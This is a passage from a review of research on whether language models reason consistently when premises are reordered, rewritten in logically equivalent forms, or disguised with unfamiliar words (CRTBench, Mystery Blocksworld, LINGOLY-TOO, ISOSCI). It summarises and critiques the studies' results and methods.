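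An AI judge found that models' most common error on the Hindi questions it had rated excellent was attaching a number to the wrong person or thing. A model that makes this mistake has misread the question, though its arithmetic may be correct. The result shows that unusual word order can make a model misread a problem, but not whether premise order would still affect a model that had read the problem correctly.

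### Order inside the model

Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that stable answers went with internal representations that changed with the order of the premises in 16 small models (1 to 8 billion parameters). One might expect the opposite, that a model with a stable procedure would also ignore the order internally.

The models answered questions about lists of rules such as F(3) = 7, G(7) = −2, F(5) = 9 and G(9) = 4. To find G(F(3)), a model has to use F(3) = 7, then G(7) = −2, and ignore the other two rules. Tao wrote 100 problems for each of three levels of difficulty and presented the rules of each problem in the same 50 orders. She recorded the models' representations, the lists of numbers that a model computes internally as it reads a prompt, and averaged them over the whole prompt.

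Her measure compares two kinds of variation:

separation = variation between the average representations of different orders / variation among problems in the same order

Suppose, for simplicity, that each representation is a single number. If the averages for two orders are 2 and 4, each lies 1 away from the overall average of 3, so the variation between orders is 1² = 1. If the problems within each order lie 0.5 away from their own average, the variation within orders is 0.5² = 0.25, and the separation is 1 / 0.25 = 4.

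Models that separated the orders more clearly also tended to be more accurate. The rank correlations were 0.86, 0.73 and 0.62 at the three levels of difficulty (1 would mean that both measures ranked the models identically). After Tao controlled for model size, the correlations fell to 0.82, 0.65 and 0.47. The last correlation, for problems with three steps instead of two, was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.078).

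This doesn't show that representing order makes a model more accurate. Many of the 16 models are related, and the measure may reflect only the positions of the rules in the text. A model can also get a high score because it represents different problems in similar ways, which makes the denominator small.

The result is evidence against the idea that a stable procedure requires representations that are unaffected by the order of the premises. A program that searches a list has to track its position, so its internal state depends on the list's order even though its instructions stay the same. These models also read from left to right and can use only the preceding text when they process a rule, so some trace of the order is almost unavoidable.

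A stable procedure needs to find the right rule and apply it correctly wherever the rule appears in the prompt. The order of the premises could still become irrelevant later, for example once a model has found that F(3) is 7 and only needs to look up G(7). Tao measured representations of the prompt before the model began its answer, so her results don't rule this out. Her results also make it harder to treat a difference in a model's internal values between two versions of a problem as a sign of faulty reasoning.

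### Order effects in people

In people, the effect of premise order depends on the kind of inference. Girotto, Mazzocco and Tasso (1997) studied arguments with one rule and one fact. In *modus ponens*, the rule "If the switch is on, the lamp is lit" and the fact "The switch is on" lead to "The lamp is lit". In *modus tollens*, the same rule and the fact "The lamp is not lit" lead to "The switch is not on", which people find harder. People drew significantly more correct conclusions in modus tollens when the fact came before the rule, but the order made no difference in modus ponens.

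The psychologists had predicted this from the theory that people reason by imagining possible situations. When people hear the rule, they first picture a lit lamp and don't consider an unlit one. If they hear first that the lamp is not lit, they have to include that case from the start.

Chen and colleagues used only modus ponens, and they cite Girotto and colleagues when they describe models as much more order-sensitive than people. But the two tasks are hard to compare, because Girotto's team swapped a rule with a fact in a two-line argument, whereas Chen's team shuffled up to 12 rules and never gave those problems to people. People do show order effects with longer descriptions. In *The mental model theory of spatial reasoning re-examined*, participants had to work out how objects were arranged from a set of statements, one of which left the arrangement partly open. They found the problem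 easier when that statement came last than when it came first.

Even in two-line arguments, the effect of premise order varies between models, with no single human-like pattern. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested arguments that combine a generalization that allows exceptions, such as "birds fly", with a statement about a particular case. For arguments resembling modus tollens, putting the particular case first helped GPT-4o models when the prompt contained no solved examples, but it made GPT-4 Turbo models perform worse.

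Reordering can also prevent errors. Richardson, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning*, tested 38 models on 383 problems designed to provoke mistakes that a theory of human reasoning predicts. In one problem, the first premise is that either reality warping moves matter or precognition bends space. The second is that reality warping either moves matter or doesn't, which is always true. Google's Gemma 2 9B wrongly concluded that reality warping moves matter.

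When the researchers reversed the premises, each model replaced between 20% and 88% of its fallacies with correct answers. They report a significant effect for 27 of the 38 models. But a model that answers partly at random would also correct some of its errors on a second try, and the study reports no rerun with the premises in their original order. The percentages also leave out any correct answers that became fallacies after the reversal. In the printed example, the reversed version is about bioengineered organisms instead of psychic powers, so the change of subject may have helped the model answer correctly.

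Richardson and colleagues describe the effect as similar to the one in people and cite the 1997 experiments. In those experiments, however, premise order had no significant effect on fallacies about if-then rules, such as concluding that a switch must be on because the lamp is lit. The fallacies in the 2025 study mostly involve either-or statements, so the two findings don't contradict each other. But the 1997 experiments don't show that reversing the premises blocks fallacies in people.

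## Rewriting premises and questions in logically equivalent forms

Besides reordering statements, researchers can rewrite the statements themselves using the laws of logic, so that the new version is true in exactly the same situations as the old one. Four such rewrites are common in these tests.

| Rewrite | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Contraposition | All birds can fly. | Anything that cannot fly is not a bird. |
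| Double negation | The ground is wet. | It is not the case that the ground is not wet. |
| Converse relation | Amy is in front of Bob. | Bob is behind Amy. |
| Quantifier rewriting | Not all birds can fly. | Some birds cannot fly. |

Contraposition swaps the two halves of a rule and negates both. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LGMT*, illustrate it with the rule that all birds can fly, which becomes "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". Swapping the halves without negating them would give "Anything that can fly is a bird", which is a different claim. Converse relations are pairs such as "in front of" and "behind", where replacing one with the other and swapping the people keeps the meaning the same. Quantifiers are words such as "all", "some" and "no". A negation in front of "all" can move further into the sentence if "all" becomes "some", so "Not all birds can fly" becomes "Some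 birds cannot fly".

These rewrites don't change what follows from the premises, but they can make it harder or easier to see. Given "If it is raining, the ground is wet" and "It is raining", it follows directly that the ground is wet. If the rule is instead "If the ground is not wet, it is not raining", the solver has to notice that dry ground would rule out rain. This is modus tollens, which people find harder than modus ponens, the inference used in the first version. A solver with a stable procedure might first convert every rule to the same standard form, and would then reach the same answer with an extra step.

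### One question in five versions

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, built a benchmark called CRTBench from 350 question families. Each has an original and four reformulations, and the model must answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined". In one family, the original says that if it is raining, the ground is wet, and that it is raining, then asks whether the ground is wet. The reformulations are:

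- the contrapositive of the rule, with the same question
- a double negation ("Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?")
- a negated question ("Is the ground not wet?"), for which the correct answer becomes "No"
- a light rewording ("Is the ground made wet?"), which Gu and Chen label passive voice and use as a control for changes of wording

In some categories, a quantifier rewrite or one of De Morgan's laws replaces one of these. De Morgan's laws turn "not both A and B" into "not A or not B", for example. The table gives the results in percent. The "high effort" setting makes the model reason at length before answering, and the other GPT-5.4 rows are for runs with this reasoning switched off.

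| Model | Originals | Whole families | Contrapositive | Double negation | Negated question | Passive voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9 | 60.3 | 72.4 | 84.6 | 94.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high effort | 96.0 | 85.4 | 94.5 | 92.3 | 94.0 | 98.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9 | 86.6 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 98.6 | 98.7 |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 92.9 | 86.6 | 93.4 | 95.4 | 92.3 | 99.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 92.8 | 93.1 | 96.9 | 94.0 |
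| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9 | 89.4 | 95.9 | 96.0 | 98.6 | 94.3 |
| o4-mini | 98.6 | 96.9 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.1 | 99.7 |

The rates for the separate versions nearly predict GPT-5.4-mini's drop from 98.9% to 60.3%. If errors on the four main reformulations were independent, the model would get all four right in about 57% of families (0.724 × 0.846 × 0.946 × 0.987). This estimate is rough because not every family contains all four, but it is close to the observed 60.3%. The family score therefore adds little information beyond the separate rates.

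Compounding of the original error rate accounts for only about 4 of the 39 points. If GPT-5.4-mini had handled every version as well as the originals, it would have solved about 95% of families (0.989⁵). Nearly all the rest comes from the contrapositives and double negations, which the model got wrong much more often. The published rates imply roughly 160 failures on reformulations across 139 inconsistent families, so in more than 100 of those families the model failed on just one reformulation.

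Which rewrites cause the inconsistency depends on the model. Gu and Chen conclude that logical rewrites cause it and that surface rewording is harmless, which is true of GPT-5.4-mini. But Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on the passive-voice versions than on contrapositives or double negations, and Claude Sonnet 4 did about equally badly on all three.

Some items labeled contrapositive are not contrapositives. In the nested negation category, one original asks whether it is true that cats are mammals, and its "contrapositive" is "If someone claimed cats are not mammals, would that claim be incorrect?" The original contains no if-then statement to contrapose, and the new question is another double negation. Up to 50 of the 290 contrapositive items belong to this category. GPT-5.4-mini failed about 80 of the 290, so even if it missed all 50 of these, about 30 failures in other categories would remain.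 The model probably does have trouble with contrapositives, but its 72.4% score does not measure that alone.

Double negation poses a separate difficulty because people often answer negative questions loosely. "No" in reply to "Is the ground not wet?" can mean either that the ground is dry or that it is wet. Still, high reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4's family consistency on nested negation from 50% to 94%. More reasoning probably would not have led the model to the expected answers so reliably if the wording were too ambiguous to interpret.

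### Whether "all" implies "some"

High effort improved GPT-5.4 in several categories but left its overall family consistency at 86.6%, because its score on the 50 quantifier families fell from 92% to 20%. Gu and Chen call this an overcautious failure. GPT-5.4 answered "Cannot be determined" to five of the 250 questions in these families with reasoning switched off, and to 119 with high effort. Gu and Chen marked all 119 answers wrong. It got the other 131 questions right, so it never said "yes" where they expected "no" or the reverse.

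These answers may not be mistakes. Suppose a question says that all unicorns are hairy animals and asks whether some unicorns are hairy animals. In traditional Aristotelian logic, the answer is yes, because a statement about all unicorns presupposes that there are some. Logicians call this assumption existential import. In modern logic, the statement means only that anything that is a unicorn is a hairy animal, which is true even if there are no unicorns. It doesn't follow that any hairy unicorns exist, so the correct answer is "Cannot be determined".

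Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A Syllogistic Probe*, tested whether models follow traditional or modern logic on syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion about how three classes overlap. Traditional logic accepts 24 forms as valid, while modern logic accepts only 15 of these because the other nine need the assumption that a class has members. They filled all 24 forms with 100 sets of terms whose classes do have members, and another 100 in which one class is empty.

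GPT-5 accepted every argument in the 15 forms that modern logic allows and rejected every argument in the other nine, even when the classes obviously had members. The reasoning model o3 did almost the same. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, accepted about 93% of all the English arguments and so mostly followed the traditional convention. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, also moved toward the modern convention when it used reasoning. On English arguments about classes that have members, it accepted 85.5% without reasoning and 64.8% with it, close to the 62.5% (15 out of 24) that modern logic allows. The prompt may have encouraged this shift, because it asked the models to consider whether the classes were empty. One larger Qwen model moved slightly the other way.

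Zang and colleagues did not test GPT-5.4, but their results suggest an alternative explanation for its behavior on CRTBench. If the quantifier labels are correct only when the classes have members, a model that reasons longer and applies modern logic, which does not assume that they do, will answer "Cannot be determined" more often and lose points.

The published counts only partly fit this explanation. GPT-5.4 gave the disputed answer to 24 of the 50 originals, 26 of the negated questions and 26 of the quantifier rewrites, as one would expect if about half the families depended on existential import. But it also gave that answer to 38 of the double negations. In at least 14 families, it answered the original as expected but gave the disputed answer to the double negation, although double negation makes no difference under either convention. The contrapositives account for only the remaining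 five disputed answers. A contrapositive premise doesn't establish that a class has members either, so GPT-5.4 should have answered those versions the same way as their originals, unless they also asked a different question.

Gu and Chen don't print any of the quantifier families, and they promise to release the questions and the models' answers only after the paper is accepted. Without the questions, nobody else can tell how many of the 119 answers were wrong. A simple way to find out would be to add a sentence to every prompt saying that each class has at least one member, then run the model again. If the disputed answers disappeared, the problem would lie in the labels.

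Other researchers have addressed the ambiguity explicitly. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) specifies that every class has members and notes that this affects some labels. SemEval-2026 Task 11, a shared challenge in which teams build systems for syllogisms, makes the same assumption. The standard theorem-proving program Prover9 does not, so one team's software added the missing "some" statements automatically, as described in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026).

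The same counts conflict with the per-version rates in the table. Gu and Chen define each rate as the share of families in which the model got both the original and that version right. GPT-5.4 at high effort got 38 of 350 double negations wrong, so its rate for that version could be at most 89.1%, yet they report 95.4%. The reported rates probably count matching answers, whether right or wrong. This makes little difference for GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning, which missed only four originals, but it hides many of GPT-5.4's disputed answers.

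Reasoning has a much clearer effect outside the quantifier category. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4's family consistency on the other 300 families rose from 85.7% to 97.7%. GPT-5.4-mini gained 25.1 points on the full benchmark with reasoning, but only 1.4 points when Gu and Chen instead told it to think step by step.

### Several rewrites in one problem

The questions in CRTBench are short, and each version contains one main change. *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses double negation, De Morgan's laws and material implication to rewrite the rules in multi-step deductions. Material implication turns "If it is raining, the ground is wet" into "It is not raining, or the ground is wet". In the hardest set, a program picked one of these rewrites at random for each step.

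Liu and colleagues tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the open model Qwen3-Next-80B. The models changed between 21.1% and 37.5% of their answers when the rules were restated in a logically equivalent form, about 20 percentage points more than when the original prompts were run twice. Accuracy fell by up to 20 points. Because Liu and colleagues measured this baseline, which Gu and Chen did not, random variation on the original prompts can't explain the result.

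They also argue that the cause is a failure to recognize equivalence, not greater difficulty in the rewritten problems. To test this, they compared two rewritten sets, material implication and mixed. o3 often answered one problem in a matched pair correctly and the other incorrectly, at similar rates in each direction (12.5% and 10.8%). They reason that if difficulty were responsible, most changes would go from right to wrong.

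But that would follow only if one set were harder than the other. The changes between the two sets would also balance if rewriting made both about equally harder than the originals. The drop in accuracy from the originals shows that the rewritten problems were harder for these models. Liu and colleagues also repeated only the original prompts, so their baseline may be too low for the rewritten ones.

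Logically equivalent texts may not be equally easy to interpret. Zhou and colleagues devised 20 kinds of change and tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and o4-mini, on 3,091 pairs of problems. The models were particularly sensitive to renamed symbols and rewritten conclusions. One rewritten conclusion is "TikTok has chat features or video features, or five times five equals one". The false statement at the end doesn't change the logical meaning, but no one would normally write it, and a reader might suspect a trick.

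*InvariantBench* (Wasi, Khan and colleagues, ICML 2026) covers a much wider range, with 1,200 problems in four equivalent forms each, across 16 tasks. Among 15 models, accuracy fell by 1% to 5% for strong models and by more than 10 points for smaller ones. Full consistency was below 5% for most models, over 48% for the best systems and over 98% for people.

The accuracy figures agree with the modest losses in other studies, but the consistency figures are harder to interpret. If full consistency means getting all four forms right and errors are independent, a consistency rate below 5% implies an accuracy below about 47% (0.47⁴ is about 0.05). If errors cluster on the same problems, the implied accuracy is even lower. So either most of these models got more than half the questions wrong, or the measure requires more than four correct answers.

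### People in a line

Jiang and Zhai provide the most controlled test of converse relations, using their lists of people in a line. They rewrite "James is in front of Andrew" as "Andrew is behind James". Their program controls each change separately, so they can distinguish the effect of new wording from the effect of a new order.

The table shows accuracy on lists of 4 to 1,024 people, in percent. GPT-5 used minimal reasoning.

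| Change to the prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (same prompt again) | 93.4 | 95.0 |
| New order only | 93.2 | 93.6 |
| 25% of comparisons rewritten | 92.6 | 89.3 |
| 50% rewritten | 90.3 | 84.8 |
| 75% rewritten | 90.5 | 86.1 |
| 100% rewritten | 84.1 | 82.4 |
| 100% rewritten and new order | 84.1 | 82.9 |

Reshuffling alone made little difference, but rewriting every comparison lowered GPT-4.1's score by a further 9.1 points and GPT-5's by a further 11.2. Each figure is based on 1,800 prompts and has a margin of error of less than two points, so the drops from full rewriting are far too large to be chance. Mixing the two phrases can't explain them either, because a fully rewritten list uses only "behind" and the original uses only "in front of". These models apparently handle one of the two phrases better than the other.

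The shortcut of checking a single comparison at one end of the line still works, so the errors don't show that the models lost track of a long chain. Jiang and Zhai therefore describe their results as a test of reliability on larger inputs rather than of multistep inference. A model that fails may have overlooked the one sentence it needed or misread its direction. Errors also occur on shorter lists. With eight people, GPT-5's accuracy was 99.5% on the original problems and 95.5% on versions with some comparisons rewritten.

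Changing the vocabulary had an even larger effect. Jiang and Zhai replaced "in front of" and "behind" with "left" and "right", keeping the people, their order and the sequence of the comparisons the same. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original versions fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, and GPT-5's from 94.1% to 80.4%. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, improved from 81.4% to 86.2% and overtook both, so the models' ranking depended on which pair of words the problems used.

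GPT-4.1 lost accuracy partly because it answered "yes" to 78% of the left/right questions, when "yes" was correct for only half. Its accuracy was higher on the rewritten left/right lists, at 83.8%. Using a converse relation can therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on the vocabulary.

In another test, Jiang and Zhai swapped the names and added a negation, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" became "Bob is not in front of Amy". The two sentences are equivalent only if no two people can stand side by side. On lists of up to 256 people, Qwen3.5-27B gave matching answers to 81.8% of repeated prompts, 75.2% of pairs with an ordinary rewrite and 60.2% of pairs with a negated one. For GPT-5, the figures were 97.0%, 92.9% and 90.0%.

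Jiang and Zhai also tried a second task, with up to 128 made-up rules. They wrote each rule in two forms, "If a and b, then c" and "c holds whenever a and b hold". Average accuracy differed by less than two points between the forms for all eight models, but the models got exactly one version right in 18% to 32% of pairs. These mismatches are weak evidence about the effect of wording, because Jiang and Zhai did not repeat any prompts in this test. With 32 rules, every model's accuracy was within four points of chance, and a model that guesses will often give different answers to the two versions.

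### Reasoning effort and longer lists

Jiang and Zhai then varied GPT-5.4's reasoning effort while keeping the prompts the same. The table shows its accuracy in percent for lists of up to 1,024 people and for a separate test with 2,048.

| Effort | Original, up to 1,024 | Rewritten, up to 1,024 | Original, 2,048 | Rewritten, 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 82.6 | 67.0 | 67.5 |
| Low | 97.7 | 96.9 | 64.5 | 53.0 |
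| Medium | 99.4 | 98.8 | 85.0 | 61.5 |
| High | 99.9 | 99.4 | 94.0 | 65.0 |

For lists of up to 1,024 people, reasoning nearly eliminated both the errors and the gap between versions. Even low reasoning effort raised accuracy on the originals by 20.6 points and the share of matching answers from 79.2% to 96.0%. At medium and high effort, GPT-5.4 still wrote about two-thirds more reasoning for the rewritten lists than for the originals, a difference that accuracy scores alone would not have shown. People similarly needed more time for the harder monster puzzle.

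At 2,048 people, the gap returned. With high effort, GPT-5.4 got 94.0% of the originals right but only 65.0% of the rewritten versions, and it had not run out of room for its reasoning. Jiang and Zhai warn that the longest lists also differ in how the program rewrote them, so this result does not establish that reasoning makes a model consistent only up to a certain length.

In this experiment's shorter lists, the program rewrote an unbroken run of comparisons at the back of the line, so the word "behind" was a clue that someone stood near the back. At 2,048 people, the program selected each comparison for rewriting separately, which removed the clue. The clue seems to have helped GPT-5.4, at least without reasoning. Its accuracy on the shorter rewritten lists fell from 82.6% to 74.9% when Jiang and Zhai spread the rewritten comparisons through them at random. The clue would also explain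 why, without reasoning, GPT-5.4 did better on the rewritten lists than on the originals.

The original lists had the same format at every length, so their decline from nearly 100% to 94.0% can be attributed to length. The much larger decline on the rewritten lists could come from length, the new pattern of rewriting, or both. Testing lists of 1,024 people with randomly placed rewrites and high reasoning effort would help separate these causes, but Jiang and Zhai report results for randomly placed rewrites at that length only without reasoning.

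Longer reasoning can also create a new kind of inconsistency when a model has a token limit. Jiang and Zhai let Qwen3.5-27B write up to 24,000 tokens per answer. When it finished, it was right on 100% of the originals and 99.6% of the rewritten lists. But it often didn't finish, and counting unfinished answers as wrong lowered these scores to 87.0% and 79.1%. Nearly all of that gap of almost eight points comes from unfinished answers.

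## Moving the same structure into unfamiliar words or another subject

Logical rewrites don't change a problem's subject, so anything a model remembers about it can still help. Other tests keep the structure but replace the content, either with words unrelated to the task or with material from another branch of science. Remembered facts and phrases should then be useless, and the model has to work from the rules in the prompt. Renamed variables and nonsense rules such as "If fum, then wozz" do this on a small scale.

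### A block puzzle in disguise

Blocksworld is a classic planning puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks on a table. The solver can hold only one block at a time and can't move a block that has another on top of it. Suppose block C is on block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is a stack with B on A and A on C. One plan is to unstack C from A, put C down, pick up A, stack A on C, pick up B, and stack B on A.

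Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University created Mystery Blocksworld by replacing the names of this puzzle's actions and conditions with unrelated words. It is part of PlanBench, a planning benchmark they began in 2022.

| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| pick up | attack |
| put down | succumb |
| stack | overcome |
| unstack | feast |
| the block is clear | province |
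| the block is on the table | planet |
| the hand is empty | harmony |
| the hand holds the block | pain |
| one block is on another | craves |

In the disguised version, the plan above begins "feast Block C from Block A". Each plan for the original has an exact counterpart in the disguised version, and a conventional planning program solves both equally well because it doesn't use the meanings of names.

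The examples in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) show, however, that the two prompts differ in format as well as vocabulary. The original explains the rules in ordinary sentences, such as "I can only put down a block that I am holding," while the disguised version lists the conditions and effects of each action. This change of format could cause part of any drop in accuracy.

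### From near zero to small losses

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports results on 600 problems with three to five blocks. Among models without reasoning training, Llama 3.1 405B solved the most original problems, 62.6%, but only 0.8% of the disguised versions. None of these models reached 5% on the disguised versions. Even when the prompt explained how to translate the strange words back, GPT-4 solved only 10%, compared with about 35% of the originals. Unless GPT-4 failed to apply the translation, unfamiliar vocabulary was not its only difficulty.

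The reasoning model o1-preview solved 97.8% of the original problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The disguise had been public for two years, so Valmeekam and colleagues also made a new one from random strings, and o1-preview scored 37.3% on it. For that test they also switched to a formal planning notation, which may explain part of the further drop. A later paper, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), reports a similar drop on delivery-planning problems, from 94% to 52%.

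Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, used formal notation throughout, which avoided the change of format. They gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an older Alibaba model without reasoning training, the same 40 Blocksworld problems several times, replacing more of the names with meaningless strings each time. It solved 27 with no names replaced and 16 with all replaced. That drop is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is probably real. But the extra failures included malformed actions, and a model that plans correctly but miscopies one meaningless name also fails.

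The newer models in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) lose much less performance when random strings replace all the names. The paper, since updated with a 2026 model, covers 360 new tasks in eight planning domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The table shows the number of tasks solved, first with the original names and then with the random strings.

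| Solver | All 360 tasks | 45 Blocksworld tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 → 0 | 3 → 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 → 93 | 19 → 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 → 152 | 21 → 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 → 142 | 28 → 25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 → 203 | 35 → 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 → 231 | 34 → 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 → 234 | 29 → 29 |

GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its solved tasks when they were disguised, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6%. Each model had one attempt per task, with no resampling baseline, so part of Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss of 14 tasks could be chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote considerably more reasoning for the disguised tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

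Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning showed that it consistently recognized four of the eight disguised domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone, so it may have drawn on remembered strategies. But recognition doesn't explain why the model's loss was so small, because it lost a net seven tasks both in the domains it recognized (from 104 to 97) and in those it did not (from 141 to 134).

### Misleading words and meaningless ones

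The choice of replacement words can greatly affect a model's accuracy. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, on four-block puzzles with 20 sets of names. It solved 96% of the puzzles with their original names. The table shows its accuracy with eight of the other sets.

| Words for pick up, put down, stack, unstack | Solved |
|---|---|
| plant, harvest, nurture, prune | 5% |
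| open, close, connect, disconnect | 5% |
| release, grasp, separate, combine | 7% |
| prosecute, acquit, testify, appeal | 14% |
| flixate, grample, chonder, sprill | 29% |
| attack, succumb, overcome, feast | 33% |
| whisper, banish, entangle, unmask | 48% |
| tltezi, jchntg, deesdu, xavirm | 65% |

QwQ did best with the random strings because it recognized the puzzle as Blocksworld. It then needed only about 2,000 tokens of reasoning, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for typical solutions under the other disguises. Replacing words with meaningless strings therefore doesn't always prevent a model from using what it remembers about a puzzle.

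Kharlapenko and colleagues suggest that words from one coherent subject, such as gardening, make it harder for the model to ignore their usual meanings. That can't be the whole explanation, since a set of cooking words gave 27%. Some of the worst sets also contradict the actions they name, using "release" for picking a block up and "grasp" for putting it down. On the Putnam problems, misleading variable names did no more harm than unrelated ones, but those names only labeled quantities, while the words here describe what each action does.

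Some of QwQ's failures may be unfinished answers. Its reasoning averaged about 16,000 tokens on the standard disguise, and the researchers cut it off at 24,576.

QwQ also seems to work out a meaning for each action that doesn't depend on the action's name. As the reasoning went on, its internal representations of the same action under different names became more alike. Inserting an average of these representations at an early stage raised accuracy by 1.4 to 1.8 points in the conditions where the gain was significant. This is evidence of a shared procedure, but the gain is very small compared with the gap between 5% and 96%.

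### Respelled languages

*LINGOLY-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for school students. A problem gives words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations. The student works out the grammar from these examples and uses it to translate something new. A model that has already learned the language can translate without working out the grammar from the examples.

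To prevent this, the researchers respelled each language by exchanging its letters consistently throughout a problem. They couldn't exchange letters freely, because the solution often depends on how sounds are related. In Turkish, the ending that means "without" takes its vowel from the vowel before it:

- after *e* or *i*, it is *-siz*
- after *o* or *u*, it is *-suz*
- after *ö* or *ü*, it is *-süz*
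- after *a* or *ı*, it is *-sız*

*Ev* means "house" and *evsiz* means "homeless". Swapping *e* with *o* and *i* with *u* turns *evsiz* into *ovsuz*, which still follows the pattern. Swapping only *i* and *u* would give *evsuz*, which breaks it. Specialists wrote separate rules for each problem and left unchanged personal names and any borrowed words that a solver might need to recognize. They then generated up to six respelled versions of each problem.

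The best score was about 59% on the original questions and 48%, by GPT-5, on the respelled versions. When Khouja and colleagues counted only the worst result among each question's versions, GPT-5 scored 29%, though chance errors alone would lower such a score. Reasoning helped on the respelled versions, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44% with it and 30% without.

Four models also answered five problems from the 2025 contest before their publication online.

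| Model | Original | Respelled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 25% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 9% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 10% | 8% |

These models can't have memorized the official answers, but their training data may have included information about the languages. Five problems are too few to compare the models.

Another test gives direct evidence that prior knowledge helps. Khouja and colleagues removed the information needed to work out the answers, and GPT-4o still got 8% of the original questions right, compared with 2% of the respelled ones. In one case it translated "A doctor went to Wales" into correct Welsh.

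### Whether people can still solve them

Two medalists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample of the respelled problems and confirmed that the same steps still solve them. The researchers then randomly assigned 172 monolingual English speakers with university degrees to original or respelled versions of six easy problems. The average score was 21.7% on the originals and 16.0% on the respelled versions. The evidence for a difference is borderline (*p* = 0.041 in one test and 0.059 in another), and only half the participants scored above chance.

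These people probably didn't know the languages, so their loss of nearly six points suggests that respelling makes a problem harder for reasons other than lost knowledge. It would therefore be wrong to attribute the models' entire drop on the full benchmark to lost knowledge of the languages. Khouja and colleagues report that on the six problems given to people, reasoning models lost about as much as people did. For all models together, they give a loss of 8.6 points in one place and 12.8 in another, without explaining the difference.

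### More tokens or less knowledge

Common words usually take fewer tokens than unfamiliar ones. Respelling a word can break it into fragments that rarely appeared together in the model's training data. The model might then do worse because the text is harder to process, even if its method is sound.

Khouja and colleagues tried to rule this out with Aya 23 35B, a multilingual model. They made it process the foreign words one character at a time, or put a dash between all the letters, so that both versions were equally fragmented.

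| How the model read the words | Original | Respelled | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 8.7% | 5.0% | 3.7 |
| With dashes | 5.1% | 4.5% | 0.6 |
| One character at a time | 5.3% | 3.5% | 1.8 |

The paper argues that tokenization can't explain the drop, because neither change improved the scores. But breaking up the words did shrink the gap between the original and altered problems, as we would expect if familiar tokens had given the originals an advantage. Breaking up the words could also have hidden a language that the model would otherwise have recognized, so the smaller gap could come from either the loss of familiar tokens or the failure to recognize the language. The model was also too weak for a good test, with every score below 9%.

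Another finding has the same ambiguity. On the hardest problems, respelling lowered scores more for languages with more speakers, which would be expected if models know those languages better. But tokenizers also tend to split widely used languages into fewer tokens, so respelling may add more tokens in Italian than in a language with few speakers. A better check would compare the respelled versions of each problem with one another. None of them is in a real language, so if scores were lower on the versions that take more tokens, tokenization would be a likely cause.

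The objection is weaker for Blocksworld. "Plant" and "harvest" are common words that take few tokens, yet QwQ did far worse with them than with "flixate" and "grample". Fragmented text can't explain that difference. But QwQ still had to keep track of a new meaning for every word, which adds work even with a sound method.

### The same steps in another science

Moving a problem to another subject keeps the text readable but requires new facts. *ISOSCI* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) uses 144 pairs of science problems to separate knowledge from reasoning. Two problems count as isomorphic if they come from different sciences, have the same type of solution and require no facts in common. The facts they need must also match one-to-one, so that swapping the matching facts turns one solution into the other.

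One pair consists of these problems:

- **Physics:** Find the pressure of 2.0 moles of an ideal gas that fills 49.2 liters at 300 kelvin. The solver needs *PV* = *nRT* and the gas constant *R*, and the answer is about 1.0 atmosphere.
- **Chemistry:** Find the pH of a weak acid with concentration *C* = 0.10 and dissociation constant *K*ₐ = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. The solver needs pH = −log √(*K*ₐ*C*), and the answer is about 2.9.

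Both solutions consist of recalling a formula, substituting values and calculating. But the gas problem takes only multiplication and division, while the acid problem takes a square root and a logarithm. The gas constant also has no obvious counterpart in the acid formula. The match is much looser than in Mystery Blocksworld, where each action has an exact counterpart.

Abdaljalil and colleagues compared five reasoning set-ups with standard ones. In two of these comparisons, they switched reasoning on and off in the same model. They counted a gain whenever the reasoning set-up solved a problem that the standard one missed. They attributed the gain to knowledge if it appeared for only one problem in a pair, and to reasoning if it appeared for both. By this measure, knowledge accounted for the gain in 63 of the 69 pairs that had one (91.3%). They conclude that on short problems like these,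 reasoning mode mainly helps models retrieve facts.

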